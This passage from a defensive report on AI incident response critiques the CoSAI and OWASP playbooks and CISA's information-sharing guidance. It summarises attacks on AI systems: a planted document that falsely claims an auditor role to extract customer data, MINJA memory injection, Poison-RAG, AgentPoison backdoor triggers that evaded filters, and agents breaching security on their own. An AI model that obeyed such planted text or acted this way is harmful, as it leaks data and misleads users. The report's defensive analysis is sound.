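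- If it was in the agent's configuration, the playbook takes the agent offline and starts a security review.

All three branches then send the security operations centre an alert with a trace of the event, and record the incident in an internal register.

In the invented insurer's case, this playbook's first step, a scan for known attack wording, might have missed the attacker's estimate, which falsely identified the person asking as an auditor. When the scan misses an injection, the playbook ends without alerting anyone. If the scan had caught the estimate, the document branch would have filtered it but left the attacker's account active. No step searches old logs, so the insurer would not have found the nine other garages that received customers' details.

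The attack used two channels, a planted document and a long series of questions, but the playbook follows only one branch. A parallel step would let it suspend the session and filter the document at the same time.

Suspending a session can also penalise the wrong person. In one of CoSAI's case studies, an academic paper contains hidden text that asks the model for a favourable review, and the framework classes uploaded files as user input. The playbook would therefore suspend the reviewer who uploaded the paper, even though the reviewer is the victim, and leave the paper in circulation. A better rule is to check who wrote the injected text as well as how it arrived.

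CoSAI's executive summary states that every playbook should include severity criteria, eradication and recovery procedures, and prepared messages for people inside and outside the company. Of these, the prompt injection sample includes only the filtering step. It doesn't specify when to reopen a suspended session or how to test a disabled agent before bringing it back.

### Whether the samples are valid CACAO

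None of the six samples is valid under the CACAO 2.0 specification. The training data sample comes closest to being valid, and the other five share the same faults.

| Rule in CACAO 2.0 | Training data sample | Other five samples |
|---|---|---|
| State the version of the format | Yes | No |
| Use a standard unique identifier (UUID) for the playbook and each step | No | No |
| Give creation times to the millisecond | Yes | No |
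| Use only the eight step types | Yes | No; they use "decision" |
| Link steps with the specified properties | Yes | No; they use "next_step" |
| Put commands in every action step | Yes | No; they contain no commands |
| Name an executor for every action step | No | No |

The list of step types is closed, so a software maker cannot add "decision" to it. CoSAI's own summary of CACAO does not include "decision". The summary also shortens "if-condition", "while-condition" and "switch-condition" to "if", "while" and "switch", so a reader who used it to correct the samples would still produce invalid files.

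All five samples have the type "incident-response", which is not one of the eight types OASIS lists. This is a smaller fault, because OASIS allows other values if the list has nothing similar. But a team that searches its library for mitigation playbooks won't find these samples. Choosing from the list would also have exposed a gap in the prompt injection sample. It labels its document-filtering step "remediation", but a remediation playbook has to restore capabilities, and this one never does.

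The training data sample also uses "jupyter-nb" as a command type where the specification has "jupyter" (a notebook that combines code with text). CACAO requires the file to contain the whole notebook in encoded form, but the sample gives only a file name, so the recipient gets no detection code. The sample declares an anomaly threshold of 0.85, but no step passes it to the notebook. It also sets "impact" to 60 out of 100. In CACAO, impact means the disruption that running the playbook might cause, and this playbook only scans data and asks for a review. OASIS suggests that a harmless investigation could score 1. The sample's author probably meant the damage from poisoned data.

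The samples include action steps without commands. This is a fault even if the samples are meant as outlines, because CACAO allows commands that are plain instructions to people. "Suspend this session and call the security team", assigned to a named team, would have been valid and just as general. Leaving out server names and passwords would be reasonable in an outline, since OASIS accepts that most shared playbooks need changes before another organisation can use them and that some authors deliberately write at a high level.

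The first decision in the prompt injection sample could be rewritten like this, with invented identifiers:

```json
"if-condition--3f2b8c1e-6d4a-4e7b-9a15-2c8d7e0f1b36": {
  "type": "if-condition",
  "name": "Is a prompt injection present?",
  "condition": "__injection_found__:value == 'yes'",
  "on_true": "switch-condition--8a1d5e72-0c3f-4b96-8e2d-5f7a9c4b1d08",
  "on_completion": "end--c47e0b9a-1f52-4d83-b6a9-7e3d2c5f8a14"
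}
```

The playbook must declare the variable `__injection_found__`, and the scanning step must set it to "yes" or "no". If the value is "yes", the engine moves to the second decision, a switch-condition with one branch for each channel. Every branch needs its own end step. When a branch finishes, the engine returns to the decision that started it and follows `on_completion`. If the value is "no", the engine follows `on_completion` directly.

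This fixes only one step. A team would also have to add the commands and executors. It would then need to specify what happens when a command fails, which none of the six samples does. If the command to disable an agent fails, someone needs to know at once, and an alert that reports only an attempted shutdown could mislead them.

In CoSAI's table of who should maintain CACAO playbooks, security architects are accountable for the structure and the security operations team for the workflow steps. The table leaves out AI engineers, although several sample playbooks reset an agent or alter its memory. It also makes nobody accountable for connecting the playbooks to automation software or for signing them. A company that plans to automate its response should fill both gaps, since an unconnected playbook won't run during an incident.

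### The five case studies

After the playbooks, the framework presents five case studies. Only one concerns a financial institution, and it involved no AI system. The other four summarise research in which the researchers carried out the attacks. *Defending AI Systems*, the CoSAI post that launched the framework, nevertheless calls the five "real-world case studies" and says they include attacks on major financial institutions.

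*Breaking the Prompt Wall* tested prompt injection against ChatGPT through user input, web pages and the standing instructions of a custom assistant. The researchers needed no special access. By CoSAI's account, they produced a biased peer review, got a fictional product recommended in answer to an unrelated question, and built an assistant that kept promoting one brand of shoes. CoSAI reports no success rate, and the models it names include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. All three channels still exist, but standing instructions are easy to overlook because CoSAI's 12 log attributes omit them.

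In MINJA (memory injection attack), the attacker is an ordinary user who never accesses the agent's memory directly. The attacker's questions lead the agent to save misleading reasoning as a memory record, which the agent later retrieves when someone else asks about the same patient or product. The researchers tested the attack on a medical agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent. The attack depends on one user's questions affecting another user's answers. Giving each user a separate memory would prevent that, although some products share memory on purpose.

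*Poison-RAG* examined a recommendation system that retrieves items partly by their tags. An attacker who could edit only the tags could change which items the system showed. Tags tailored to each item worked better than one set used for every item, and hiding a popular item was easier than promoting an obscure one. CoSAI's summary is inconsistent about promotion, reporting that it largely failed but listing promotion of obscure items as an outcome in the table of attack techniques. Ordinary measures of relevance did not reveal the attack, so CoSAI recommends monitoring how often the system shows each item.

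AgentPoison is the only one of the four for which CoSAI gives attack success rates. The researchers planted malicious examples in the memory or reference documents of three agents, which handled driving, question answering and health records. A short trigger phrase in a later instruction made the agent retrieve them. CoSAI's introduction says the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time and reduced normal accuracy by no more than 1%. Its table separates retrieval, which succeeded at least 82% of the time, from the complete attack, which succeeded at least 63% of the time. The lower figure is a better measure of harm, since a retrieved record is harmless if the agent ignores it. The attacker must be able to write to the agent's memory or documents, and the trigger must appear in an instruction, so restricting who can add records is an obvious defence.

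These findings undermine the playbooks for the same attacks. According to CoSAI, the AgentPoison trigger got past filters that look for unnatural text and defences that reword the input. But the first step in the AgentPoison playbook is to check whether a monitor has detected a stealthy trigger or record, and the playbook ends if it hasn't. The memory and tag playbooks have the same structure. They rely on a "Memory Drift Detector" and a "Tag Anomaly Detector", which are descriptions of tools that a company would have to find or build. A more cautious playbook would also start when a user complains or an agent does something inexplicable, even if the monitor shows nothing.

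The fifth case is the Capital One breach of March 2019. A former Amazon Web Services employee exploited a badly configured firewall to make one of the bank's cloud servers send a request on her behalf. The reply contained temporary credentials, which gave access to more than 700 storage areas holding the data of over 106 million people. The bank logged the activity but had no alert for it, and learned of the breach from an outsider. It had formally adopted NIST's Cybersecurity Framework but did not enforce several of the controls.

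The case is relevant to AI systems because they run on the same cloud services and often hold broad permissions. It is also a useful warning to any company that plans to adopt a framework and do nothing more. But it provides no evidence on whether CoSAI's advice on prompts, memory or models works. CoSAI's summary covers the causes and consequences of the breach but not how the bank's staff contained it.

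None of the five cases records a real response to an AI incident. The research shows that the attacks are possible, which is a good reason to prepare for them, but it can't show how long a real team took to notice one, what evidence the team lacked, or whether customers would accept the assistant being offline.

### The ATLAS identifiers

Each case study ends with a table that links the attack to MITRE ATLAS, a US research non-profit's public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Shared identifiers let companies recognise that they have seen the same technique even if they describe it differently. ATLAS identifiers normally consist of "AML.T" and a number. CoSAI instead uses identifiers such as AT1070, and gives several of them more than one meaning.

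| Identifier | Names in CoSAI's framework |
|---|---|
| AT1040 | Model inversion; safety evasion; evasion of detection; safety filter bypass |
| AT1051 | Data injection; context injection via web retrieval |
| AT1081 | Feedback loop attack; goal hijacking via persistent prompts |
| AT1091 | Agent manipulation; agent instruction injection |

Some of these names overlap, but those for AT1040, model inversion and safety filter bypass, do not. Model inversion exposes private data and a safety filter bypass does not necessarily, so a reader who saw only "AT1040" in an incident record could not tell whether personal data had leaked.

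The Capital One table is headed "MITRE ATLAS", but its identifiers, such as T1190, follow the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional systems. Responders should not copy any of these numbers into an incident record or a report to another company. It is safer to describe the technique in words and look up its current identifier on MITRE's site.

### Tests of AI response playbooks

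CoSAI does not report any trial of its six sample playbooks. The closest evidence is for a different playbook, GenAI-IRF, which Tuscano and Pagna Disso published in the *Journal of Cybersecurity and Privacy*. They identified six recurring types of generative AI incident and wrote a structured response that draws on NIST's guidance, ATLAS and OWASP's list of risks for language models. They evaluated it in simulated incidents and asked AI security practitioners from universities, finance and technology companies to review it.

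The reviewers' ratings agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If the raters were sorting incidents into six equally common types, they would agree by chance about 17% of the time. A kappa of 0.88 would then mean they agreed in about 90% of cases. That would be encouraging, because two analysts could easily disagree over CoSAI's five incident domains. The playbook also scored 86.4 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire with an average score of around 68.

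Neither number shows that the playbook limits harm. Analysts can agree on an incident's type and still choose the wrong containment measure, and people can like using a procedure that doesn't help much. Tuscano and Pagna Disso also found that resolution time was shorter than with baseline procedures, which is more relevant to harm. But their abstract gives neither the size of the improvement nor the number of participants, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this result. They also tested their own playbook, in scenarios that may have suited its six incident types.

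A more convincing trial would give two groups of responders the same simulated incident. One group would use an AI playbook and the other a good general plan of similar length, since otherwise any advantage might come from just having a checklist. The incident should not fit neatly into one category, and the detector should miss it at first. Besides time, the researchers should track how many records leaked before containment, how many affected users each group found, and whether the evidence survived.

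## The OWASP guide to responding to generative AI incidents

CoSAI's sample playbooks start once a detector has found an attack. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) gives more attention to the decisions that come first: whether an event is an incident, whether someone has tampered with the AI or broken into the servers around it, and how urgently to respond. The panel behind the guide expected to have to handle generative AI incidents themselves and had found little public guidance. The guide is meant to supplement existing procedures, so it leaves out most ordinary incident work.

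OWASP published version 1.0 of the guide on 28 July 2025, three months before CoSAI's framework. It still offered that version in July 2026, although by then it had issued second versions of its guides to data security and agentic applications. The guide's detailed instructions follow NIST's older phases, as CoSAI's workflow does.

### What counts as an AI incident

OWASP defines an AI incident as any event in which an AI system's behaviour leads to "unintended, harmful, or risk-elevating outcomes". The definition doesn't require an attacker, so it covers the case of Air Canada's chatbot, which misled a passenger about bereavement fares although no one had tampered with it.

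OWASP's second example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and designed to learn from the people who talked to it. Users bombarded Tay with extremist messages, and within hours it was posting racist tweets. Microsoft shut it down within a day. Unlike Air Canada's case, which was only an AI incident, Tay was an AI security incident because users deliberately corrupted the material it learned from. They did this without breaking into Microsoft's servers.

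OWASP promises to explain why the OECD's definition of an AI incident is the best, but never does. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Responding to AI Incidents*, a presentation by two lawyers and a consultant (Bruder, Lilley and Driscoll, 2026), compares several definitions. The table below adds two from OWASP's guide, and its last two columns apply each definition to a known case. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported AI failures.

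| Definition | What it requires | Air Canada | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, cybersecurity incident | A threat to confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a breach of law or security policy | Probably not | Arguably, as an imminent threat |
| OECD, AI incident | Harm to people, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or violation of protected rights | Probably | No, because it harmed nobody |
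| EU AI Act, serious incident | Death or serious harm, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | No | No |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Yes | Probably, as near harm |
| OWASP, AI incident | An unintended, harmful or risk-elevating outcome | Yes | Yes |

The OECD's definition helps responders because it depends on harm, so they can apply it before knowing whether there was an attacker. But it would exclude EchoLeak, which OWASP uses as an example, and this may be why OWASP defined the term more broadly. OWASP also claims that no authoritative government body has defined an AI incident, which is hard to reconcile with its own reference to the EU AI Act.

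If a thief copies a model's weights from a storage server, the broader wording does not cover the theft, because the AI has behaved normally. OWASP adds that AI must play a central role in an incident's "cause or effect", which covers the theft. A company that adopts the definition should include that phrase.

The main argument for a broad definition is that a company often can't tell at first whether there was an attack. When a chatbot quotes a policy that doesn't exist, the model may have invented it, or someone may have planted a false document for it to retrieve. The customer's complaint is the same in both cases, so a team that accepts only reports of attacks would reject it before anyone had checked the retrieved documents.

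The drawback is that a security team becomes responsible for factual errors and bias. One of OWASP's examples is a system that discriminates against a demographic group in lending decisions. Someone then has to decide which loan applications to reconsider and what to tell the regulator, which is not security work. For a company with fewer than 200 employees, OWASP suggests a response team of five to seven people, some of them part-time, and handling wrong answers alone could keep them busy.

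The OWASP guide also provides little help with these cases, because all three of its detailed procedures are for attacks. A responder at Air Canada would find a severity score and a list of colleagues who could help, but no steps for correcting the chatbot's answer or finding other passengers who had received it.

Kumakaw's *Expect the unexpected*, a presentation from Google's Trust & Safety team, distinguishes cybersecurity incidents from AI incidents, which concern a model's output and logic. Bruder and colleagues point out that how an incident is classified can determine who responds, which plan they follow and which legal duties apply.

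A sensible compromise is to accept every report through one channel, check the logs for signs of an attacker, and pass the case to the product or legal team if there are none. This would fit OWASP's staffing advice, which suggests that a core team respond to every incident and other specialists join depending on the type of incident.

### Telling an AI compromise from an ordinary intrusion

OWASP divides an AI system into four layers and lists warning signs for each. This is a selection:

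| Layer | Signs of an AI compromise | Signs of an ordinary intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Model: training data, weights and behaviour | Accuracy falls for particular classes; behaviour shifts after retraining; the file's hash does not match | Files are missing or corrupted; the local copy's hash differs from the repository's |
| Implementation: code, pipelines and programming interfaces | AI code changes unexpectedly; bursts of queries could reconstruct the model | Someone misuses access keys or takes over a developer's account |
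| System: storage, computing and networks | Unauthorised users open a model; processors are busy with no scheduled job | Malware or cryptocurrency miners are present |
| Runtime: live inputs and outputs | Answers contain confidential data; someone repeats a query with small variations | Someone runs code remotely or gains extra privileges |

The two columns overlap. For example, a cryptocurrency miner keeps processors busy when no job is scheduled, so a sign in the AI column may be the first trace of malware listed in the other. OWASP also matches each layer to techniques in ATLAS and, unlike CoSAI, uses ATLAS's own identifiers. But the runtime layer has 28 entries, all unnamed and some duplicated, so an analyst would have to look up each one.

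The clearest overlap is a model file whose hash does not match, which OWASP lists on both sides. A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if any part of the file changes. A mismatch therefore shows that two files differ, but not who changed one of them, why, or whether the model now behaves differently.

Suppose a bank runs an open model on its own servers, and a routine check finds a mismatch in the model file. The responder should first stop the servers from loading the file, keep a copy as evidence and switch to a verified version. The responder should then compare the file with the copy in the bank's repository and with the publisher's signed hash. If the publisher's original is available, the responder can also compare the weights.

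| Finding | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The file matches the publisher's signed hash, but the bank's record does not | An update that nobody recorded | Confirm who approved it and correct the record |
| The file is incomplete | A failed download or a disk fault | Replace it |
| The weights are identical, but the file contains extra code | Malware hidden in a model file | Isolate the server, change its passwords and find out what the code did |
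| The weights differ, and nobody approved a change | Tampering with the model | Replace the model, test the altered copy and review its past decisions |
| The repository's copy is also wrong | A problem that began before the file reached this server | Check every system that downloaded the file |

The third finding is possible because some model formats can run code when a program loads the file. The fourth can have a legitimate cause, because engineers often convert a model to a more compact number format, which changes both the weights and the hash. The bank needs a record of approved conversions to rule this out.

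The responder then checks the access logs to see which account wrote the file and when. If an intruder used a stolen password to alter the weights, the event is both an AI compromise and an ordinary intrusion, so the bank has to replace the model and change the password. The bank also uses the date of the change to determine which of the model's decisions it must review.

A matching hash does not rule out poisoning, because every copy will match if an attacker poisoned the model before the publisher signed it.

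### Deciding to declare an incident

OWASP lists seven factors to consider before declaring an incident:

- the type of AI system and its importance to the organisation
- whether its function has failed, degraded or been manipulated
- whether the cause looks like an attack or a malfunction
- whether anyone has altered or exposed data
- which operations and connected systems depend on its output
- the possible physical, financial, reputational, legal or ethical harm
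- the effect on suppliers, customers and reporting duties

Some of these questions could take days to answer. Declaring an incident brings in people and money, so a quick assessment first is reasonable, but reversible steps such as blocking an account shouldn't wait for that assessment.

### The severity matrix

Under the OWASP guide, a company that has declared an incident scores it from 1 to 4 on five dimensions, labelled A to E. The highest score becomes the severity of the whole incident, and 4 is Critical. *GenAI Incident Severity Matrix*, a HackerNoon article by kpr, describes what appears to be the same matrix, with the same labels, scores and worked example. The article names the dimensions as AI functionality, data integrity, operational availability, reputation and remediation effort, and the levels as Low, Medium, High and Critical.

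OWASP lets organisations adapt the matrix. The invented insurer from the earlier example, whose assistant leaked customers' details to a garage's account, has written its own criteria:

| Dimension | Insurer's criterion for this score | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI functionality | The system works but breaks a rule on some tasks | The assistant answered normally but used other garages' files | 2 |
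| Data integrity | Personal data has reached an attacker | The attacker received names and addresses | 4 |
| Operational availability | A service is down, but there is a workaround | Garages telephone instead | 2 |
| Reputation | The company must notify customers | Letters go to everyone affected | 3 |
| Remediation effort | The repair requires a change of design | The search needs new access rules | 3 |

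The highest score is 4, so OWASP's rule rates the incident Critical. Averaging the scores would give 2.8, which rounds to High, because the moderate scores would partly offset the high score for the leak. OWASP's rule is better here because a working telephone line doesn't reduce the harm to a customer whose address has been stolen.

The rule also tends to raise the overall severity rating. If each of five dimensions independently had a 10% chance of scoring 4, then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, of incidents would be Critical. Real scores tend to rise together, so the share would be smaller, but a company that rates half its incidents Critical should tighten its criteria.

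Remediation effort is the most doubtful dimension of the severity score. A model whose accuracy has drifted slightly may need expensive retraining even though it has harmed nobody. If the company scores that effort as 4, the drift is rated as urgent as a data theft. Remediation effort would be better used to plan the repair than to score severity.

The *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* from Virginia's data governance office (ODGA) bases severity partly on the number of people affected. It rates an incident as Medium if it exposes the personal information of one to nine people to an unauthorised AI system. Analysts can apply a count more consistently than a word such as "serious", but a leak of nine people's medical records may do more harm than a leak of 9,000 names.

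The two scales also run in opposite directions. In Virginia's template, level 1 is Critical and level 3 is Medium, but in the matrix a score of 3 is High. Organisations that share incident reports should therefore give the level in words as well as the number.

### Estimating how far the damage has spread

OWASP calls the extent of the damage the "blast radius". In ordinary incidents, this usually means the affected machines and networks. For AI incidents, OWASP adds the affected models and datasets, the applications that rely on their output, the decisions the output influenced, the financial and reputational exposure, and any other AI systems that use the same data or results.

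The method starts with an inventory of AI systems and diagrams of how data moves between them. The team traces every system that reads the compromised component's output, then every system that reads from those, and so on. It also watches the connected systems for unusual behaviour and measures the effects using the dimensions of the severity matrix.

In the insurer's case, the planted estimate was in the search index, and nine other garages received answers that drew on it. Suppose the insurer also has a tool that summarises the assistant's conversations for managers every night. The leaked addresses would be in those summaries too, and removing the estimate from the index would not delete them. Without a diagram that includes the summary tool, the team would probably miss them.

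It helps to record both the confirmed damage and the worst that could have happened. For the insurer, the confirmed damage is 265 suspect answers, and the worst case is a leak of every claim file.

OWASP puts this estimate after the severity score, although the score depends on it. A leak that looks minor at first may turn out to involve thousands of people, so the team should rescore the incident whenever the estimate changes.

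### Response times

OWASP recommends setting deadlines for each severity level, but gives a full example only for Critical incidents:

| Step | Deadline | What the deadline covers |
|---|---|---|
| Initial containment | Under 15 minutes | Starting to limit the spread |
| Eradication | Under 4 hours | Removing the malicious component or fixing the root cause |
| Recovery | Under 8 hours | Restoring the AI service |
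| Executive notification | Immediate | Telling senior management |

The OWASP guide also suggests hourly updates for Critical incidents and daily updates for High ones, but gives no evidence for any of these figures. Virginia ODGA allows a total of four hours for assessment and containment.

Fifteen minutes is realistic only if someone is on duty and has permission to act. The insurer's attacker was active at 02:14, when a small company might have nobody at work, so OWASP suggests hiring an outside monitoring service for nights and weekends. The deadline is for starting containment, so a team could meet it while data was still leaking. OWASP also doesn't specify whether the clock starts at the alert, the declaration or the severity score. A company should start it at the alert so that a slow assessment counts as a delay.

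The later deadlines could encourage careless repairs. The insurer can remove the planted estimate within four hours, but changing the search permissions and testing them may take days. Its plan to test the assistant with its own staff for two days before letting any garages use it again would miss the eight-hour deadline. Retraining a poisoned model could take far longer. A company could keep the four-hour limit for removing the immediate threat, set a separate deadline for fixing the root cause, and count a temporary replacement, such as a telephone line, as restored service.

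### Attacks on systems, supply chains and providers

OWASP has separate procedures for three types of event:

| | Attack on an AI system | Attack on a supply chain | Attack on a third-party model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker targets | The organisation's running system or its data | Models, datasets or software obtained from others | A model that the organisation uses through a provider's service |
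| Main evidence | Prompts, answers, application and device logs | File hashes, lists of components, the model's behaviour when it runs | The customer's own record of requests and answers |
| Containment | Quarantine sessions, limit queries, isolate exposed prompts | Take the model offline and find every copy of the bad component | Replace access keys and suspend or limit requests |
| Removing the cause | Clean the data, replace altered files, retrain if necessary | Compare files with signed originals and review dependencies | Ask the provider to repair it |
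| Returning to service | Test the model against the attack and watch it closely | Roll back, retrain or replace the model | Recheck past answers and approve the provider again |

OWASP describes six methods of attacking AI systems: prompt injection, evasion, model poisoning, data exfiltration, RAG poisoning and agent exploitation. CoSAI calls evasion "model fooling". In one of OWASP's examples, researchers put a few small stickers on a road and made a Tesla steer into the wrong lane.

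The RAG poisoning category is especially useful because it covers any planted reference document, whether the document contains hidden instructions or only a false fact. A responder can therefore classify the document before working out how it affected the model's output, whereas CoSAI's categories require the responder to work that out first.

Some of the containment advice is also more practical than CoSAI's. OWASP recommends warning employees not to paste the system's output into important work during an incident, which takes little effort and slows the spread even before anyone has found the cause. OWASP also suggests checking whether public documentation reveals prompts or system details that would help the attacker.

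The supply chain procedure is mainly for organisations that build or host models. OWASP recommends keeping an AI bill of materials, an inventory of the datasets, model files and software libraries in a system. If a library turns out to be malicious, the team can search the inventory for every system that uses it. OWASP also suggests scanning model files for code that opens network connections or runs system commands. Legitimate files sometimes contain such code, so a match doesn't prove an attack, but the team should investigate it.

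A backdoor in the weights is harder to find, because there may be no suspicious code. The tools OWASP lists for advanced teams include STRIP, which mixes a suspicious input with other inputs and checks how much the model's predictions vary. If someone blends a normal photograph of a dog with several unrelated pictures, the predictions should vary, but if the photograph contains a backdoor trigger, the model may keep giving the attacker's chosen answer.

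STRIP measures the variation as entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to class i. The entropy is 0 when all the probability is on one class and 2 when it is split evenly between four. An unusually low value after blending is suspicious. But STRIP depends on a fixed set of classes, which a chatbot that writes free text doesn't have. The method may therefore not work on a chatbot, and OWASP doesn't warn readers about this.

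OWASP advises customers affected by a supply chain attack to ask the supplier for a written statement of what it repaired and what risk remains. It says they should still check the new version's signature, scan it for malicious code and compare its behaviour with earlier results.

### When the model belongs to a supplier

Many companies use a model through a provider's API and can't inspect its weights, training data or internal logs. OWASP names poisoning and backdoors as the main threats to these companies. The companies can't confirm or remove either threat, but they control what they send to the model, what they do with its answers and what records they keep.

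Suppose the insurer's provider announces that an attacker altered its model, but can't yet say when. OWASP's first step is to revoke or replace the access keys. That helps if someone has stolen a key, but it doesn't fix an altered model. The insurer should stop sending requests or limit them to harmless tasks. Bruder and colleagues warn that it can be hard to contain an attack without disabling something the business needs. The insurer can switch quickly to another provider's model only if it has already tested its prompts and filters with that model.

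OWASP directs companies that use a rented model to the procedure for providers, but that procedure leaves out some useful steps that are in the supply chain procedure: cutting the connection to the provider, disabling the code that calls the model, and replacing the related passwords and keys. These companies would benefit from reading both.

The insurer also needs to know which answers to distrust. OWASP recommends regularly sending the model "canary" inputs, fixed test questions whose normal results the customer knows. One of the measures it lists for comparing results over time is the Population Stability Index:

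PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

Here, bᵢ is the share of results in category i during a normal period and aᵢ is the share now. Suppose the insurer asks the same 200 questions every night. The model normally answers 90% correctly, refuses 8% and gets 2% wrong. One night, the figures change to 75%, 20% and 5%. The three terms are about 0.027, 0.110 and 0.027, so the PSI is about 0.16. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a major shift, so this change is moderate and worth explaining.

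The insurer can use the date of the shift as a provisional start date for its review, even if the provider never supplies a date. But a routine update by the provider could cause the same shift, and a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase wouldn't change the canary results. The insurer can use the test to raise questions with the provider, but a normal result doesn't show that the model is safe.

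Next, the insurer searches its logs for answers the model gave during the suspect period. OWASP recommends rechecking them with another provider's model or an internal method. If there are thousands, it makes sense to start with those that led to a payment, a refusal or a message to a customer. A second model can help sort them, but it may make the same mistakes as the first, so people should check the most important cases. The team can also send the suspect model invented data from an isolated environment, to look for signs of manipulation without exposing more customers.

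If the provider also stored the insurer's prompts, the attacker may have read them. OWASP treats this mostly as a legal question of whether to notify customers and regulators. The insurer needs its own record of the prompts it sent to answer that question.

The provider still has to find the root cause. OWASP tells customers to demand a detailed report, an explanation of the cause and a timetable for repairs, and to reassess the provider before relying on it again. The customer can compel an answer only through the contract, but OWASP lists checking the contract for breach notification, liability and audit rights under post-incident work, when it is too late to negotiate missing rights for that incident.

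## Sharing incident information between companies and government

The hypothetical insurer and its model provider each hold part of the evidence about the attack, and neither can tell whether the attacker has tried the same thing elsewhere. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025 to help companies pool such evidence. The playbook covers incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems.

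The first of the two exercises behind the playbook took place in June 2024 at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia. According to CISA, more than 50 experts spent four hours on a simulated incident involving an AI system and practised sharing information as they responded.

Everyone at the two exercises had volunteered to cooperate, so the exercises are little evidence of whether a company would send a report when its lawyers were worried about a lawsuit. CISA released the playbook with statements from five companies. Four (Cisco, HiddenLayer, Palo Alto Networks and Protect AI) sell security products, and the fifth, Stability AI, develops models. CISA also intended the playbook for companies that only use AI, but none of the statements came from one.

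### Filling in a report

The playbook's checklists cover what happened, how the company noticed it, which AI systems it affected, what technical traces the attacker left and how the company has responded. The table shows a draft report for the insurer, whose claims assistant leaked customers' details after an attacker planted a false estimate. The table's headings cover the same topics as the checklists but do not use CISA's wording.

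| Information | The insurer's entry | What a company often can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Hidden text in an uploaded file made an assistant reveal other customers' details | Usually nothing, once an analyst has read the logs |
| Detection | An alert after one account asked 240 questions in two hours | Earlier signs that nobody noticed |
| Dates | Upload on a Friday; questions from 02:14 the next Wednesday | The first misuse, if the company has deleted older logs |
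| AI system | A RAG assistant; the rented model's name and version | The provider's training data, filters and unannounced changes |
| Method | Indirect prompt injection; the text falsely called the reader an auditor | Whether the text works on other models |
| Technical traces | The hidden text, the file's hash and the network addresses behind the account | Traces that would reveal the next attempt |
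| Attacker | Someone with a garage's password | The person's identity |
| Effect | 265 suspect answers | The number of people affected, if the company kept no raw answers |
| Other victims | Nine garages received answers that drew on the file | Other companies that the attacker targeted |
| Response | Blocked the account, removed the file, restricted the search | Proof that a reworded prompt or a new filter will hold |

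The technical traces are less useful than after an ordinary intrusion. When one company reports a malicious file or network address, others can block it within minutes. But an attacker can reword hidden text in seconds, which also changes the file's hash. The insurer would help others more by explaining that the text claimed a privileged role, and that this worked because the search let any garage's question reach every claim file. Another company could check its own assistant for the same fault that day.

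The exact text is still worth sending, but as a clearly labelled attachment, so that nobody pastes it into an AI assistant by accident.

The insurer shouldn't wait until every row is complete, because it can send corrections later and a warning that arrives after a month of investigation protects far fewer companies.

### What CISA does with a report, and who else may see it

CISA may compare a report with others, warn other likely victims, work with the provider on a repair or publish an advisory, but it doesn't promise to do any of these in a particular case. Tatyana Bolton, who heads a coalition of industrial cybersecurity companies, argued in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) that shared information lets the government spot large campaigns that span several industries, which a single company can't do from its own logs.

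The sender controls onward sharing with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that security teams use worldwide:

- **RED**: only the individuals who receive the report
- **AMBER+STRICT**: people in the recipient's organisation who need it
- **AMBER**: those people, plus clients of the organisation who need it
- **GREEN**: the recipient's wider professional community, but no public posting
- **CLEAR**: anyone

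A recipient who wants to share a report more widely than its marking allows has to ask the sender. If the insurer marked its report RED and then stopped replying to email, the CISA analyst who read it could not warn another insurer with the same fault. To avoid this, the insurer could write two versions, marking the full report AMBER+STRICT and a one-page description of the technique, without the insurer's name, GREEN.

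The labels are a convention without legal force, so a company that fears a court case or a public records request needs legal protection.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The main US law on sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency. It covers defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators", which are roughly the facts needed to describe or identify a threat. Examples include methods of defeating a security control or tricking a legitimate user into helping an attacker. The insurer's hidden text fits this description well, even though Congress wrote the law long before anyone attacked a RAG assistant.

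The Act limits a company's liability for sharing information, exempts that information from public records requests and preserves legal privilege, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) also lists an exemption from antitrust law and confidential treatment of commercial information. The Act restricts how regulators can use a report in enforcement action against the company that sent it.

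To get these protections, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat before sharing a report, so the names and addresses in the insurer's 265 answers have to stay out. For liability protection when reporting electronically to the federal government, the company generally also has to use the Department of Homeland Security's channel, and an email to an official elsewhere may not qualify.

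The protection is also limited to the act of sharing. The insurer's customers could still sue over the leak itself, and the insurer would still have to meet any legal deadline for notifying them.

The Act is a poor fit for some AI incidents. It concerns threats to the security of information systems, so it would not obviously cover a wrong answer like the one Air Canada's chatbot gave. It excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms of use, which may rule out some jailbreaks. Control incidents are harder to classify, because an agent can breach a system's security without a human attacker.

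### Whether the Act is still in force

At the start of December 2026 the Act was in force, but only until 11 December. Congress originally gave it ten years and has since renewed it for a few months at a time:

| Dates | Status |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 11 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under the law that reopened the government |
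| 31 January to 2 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under an annual spending law |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap spending law |

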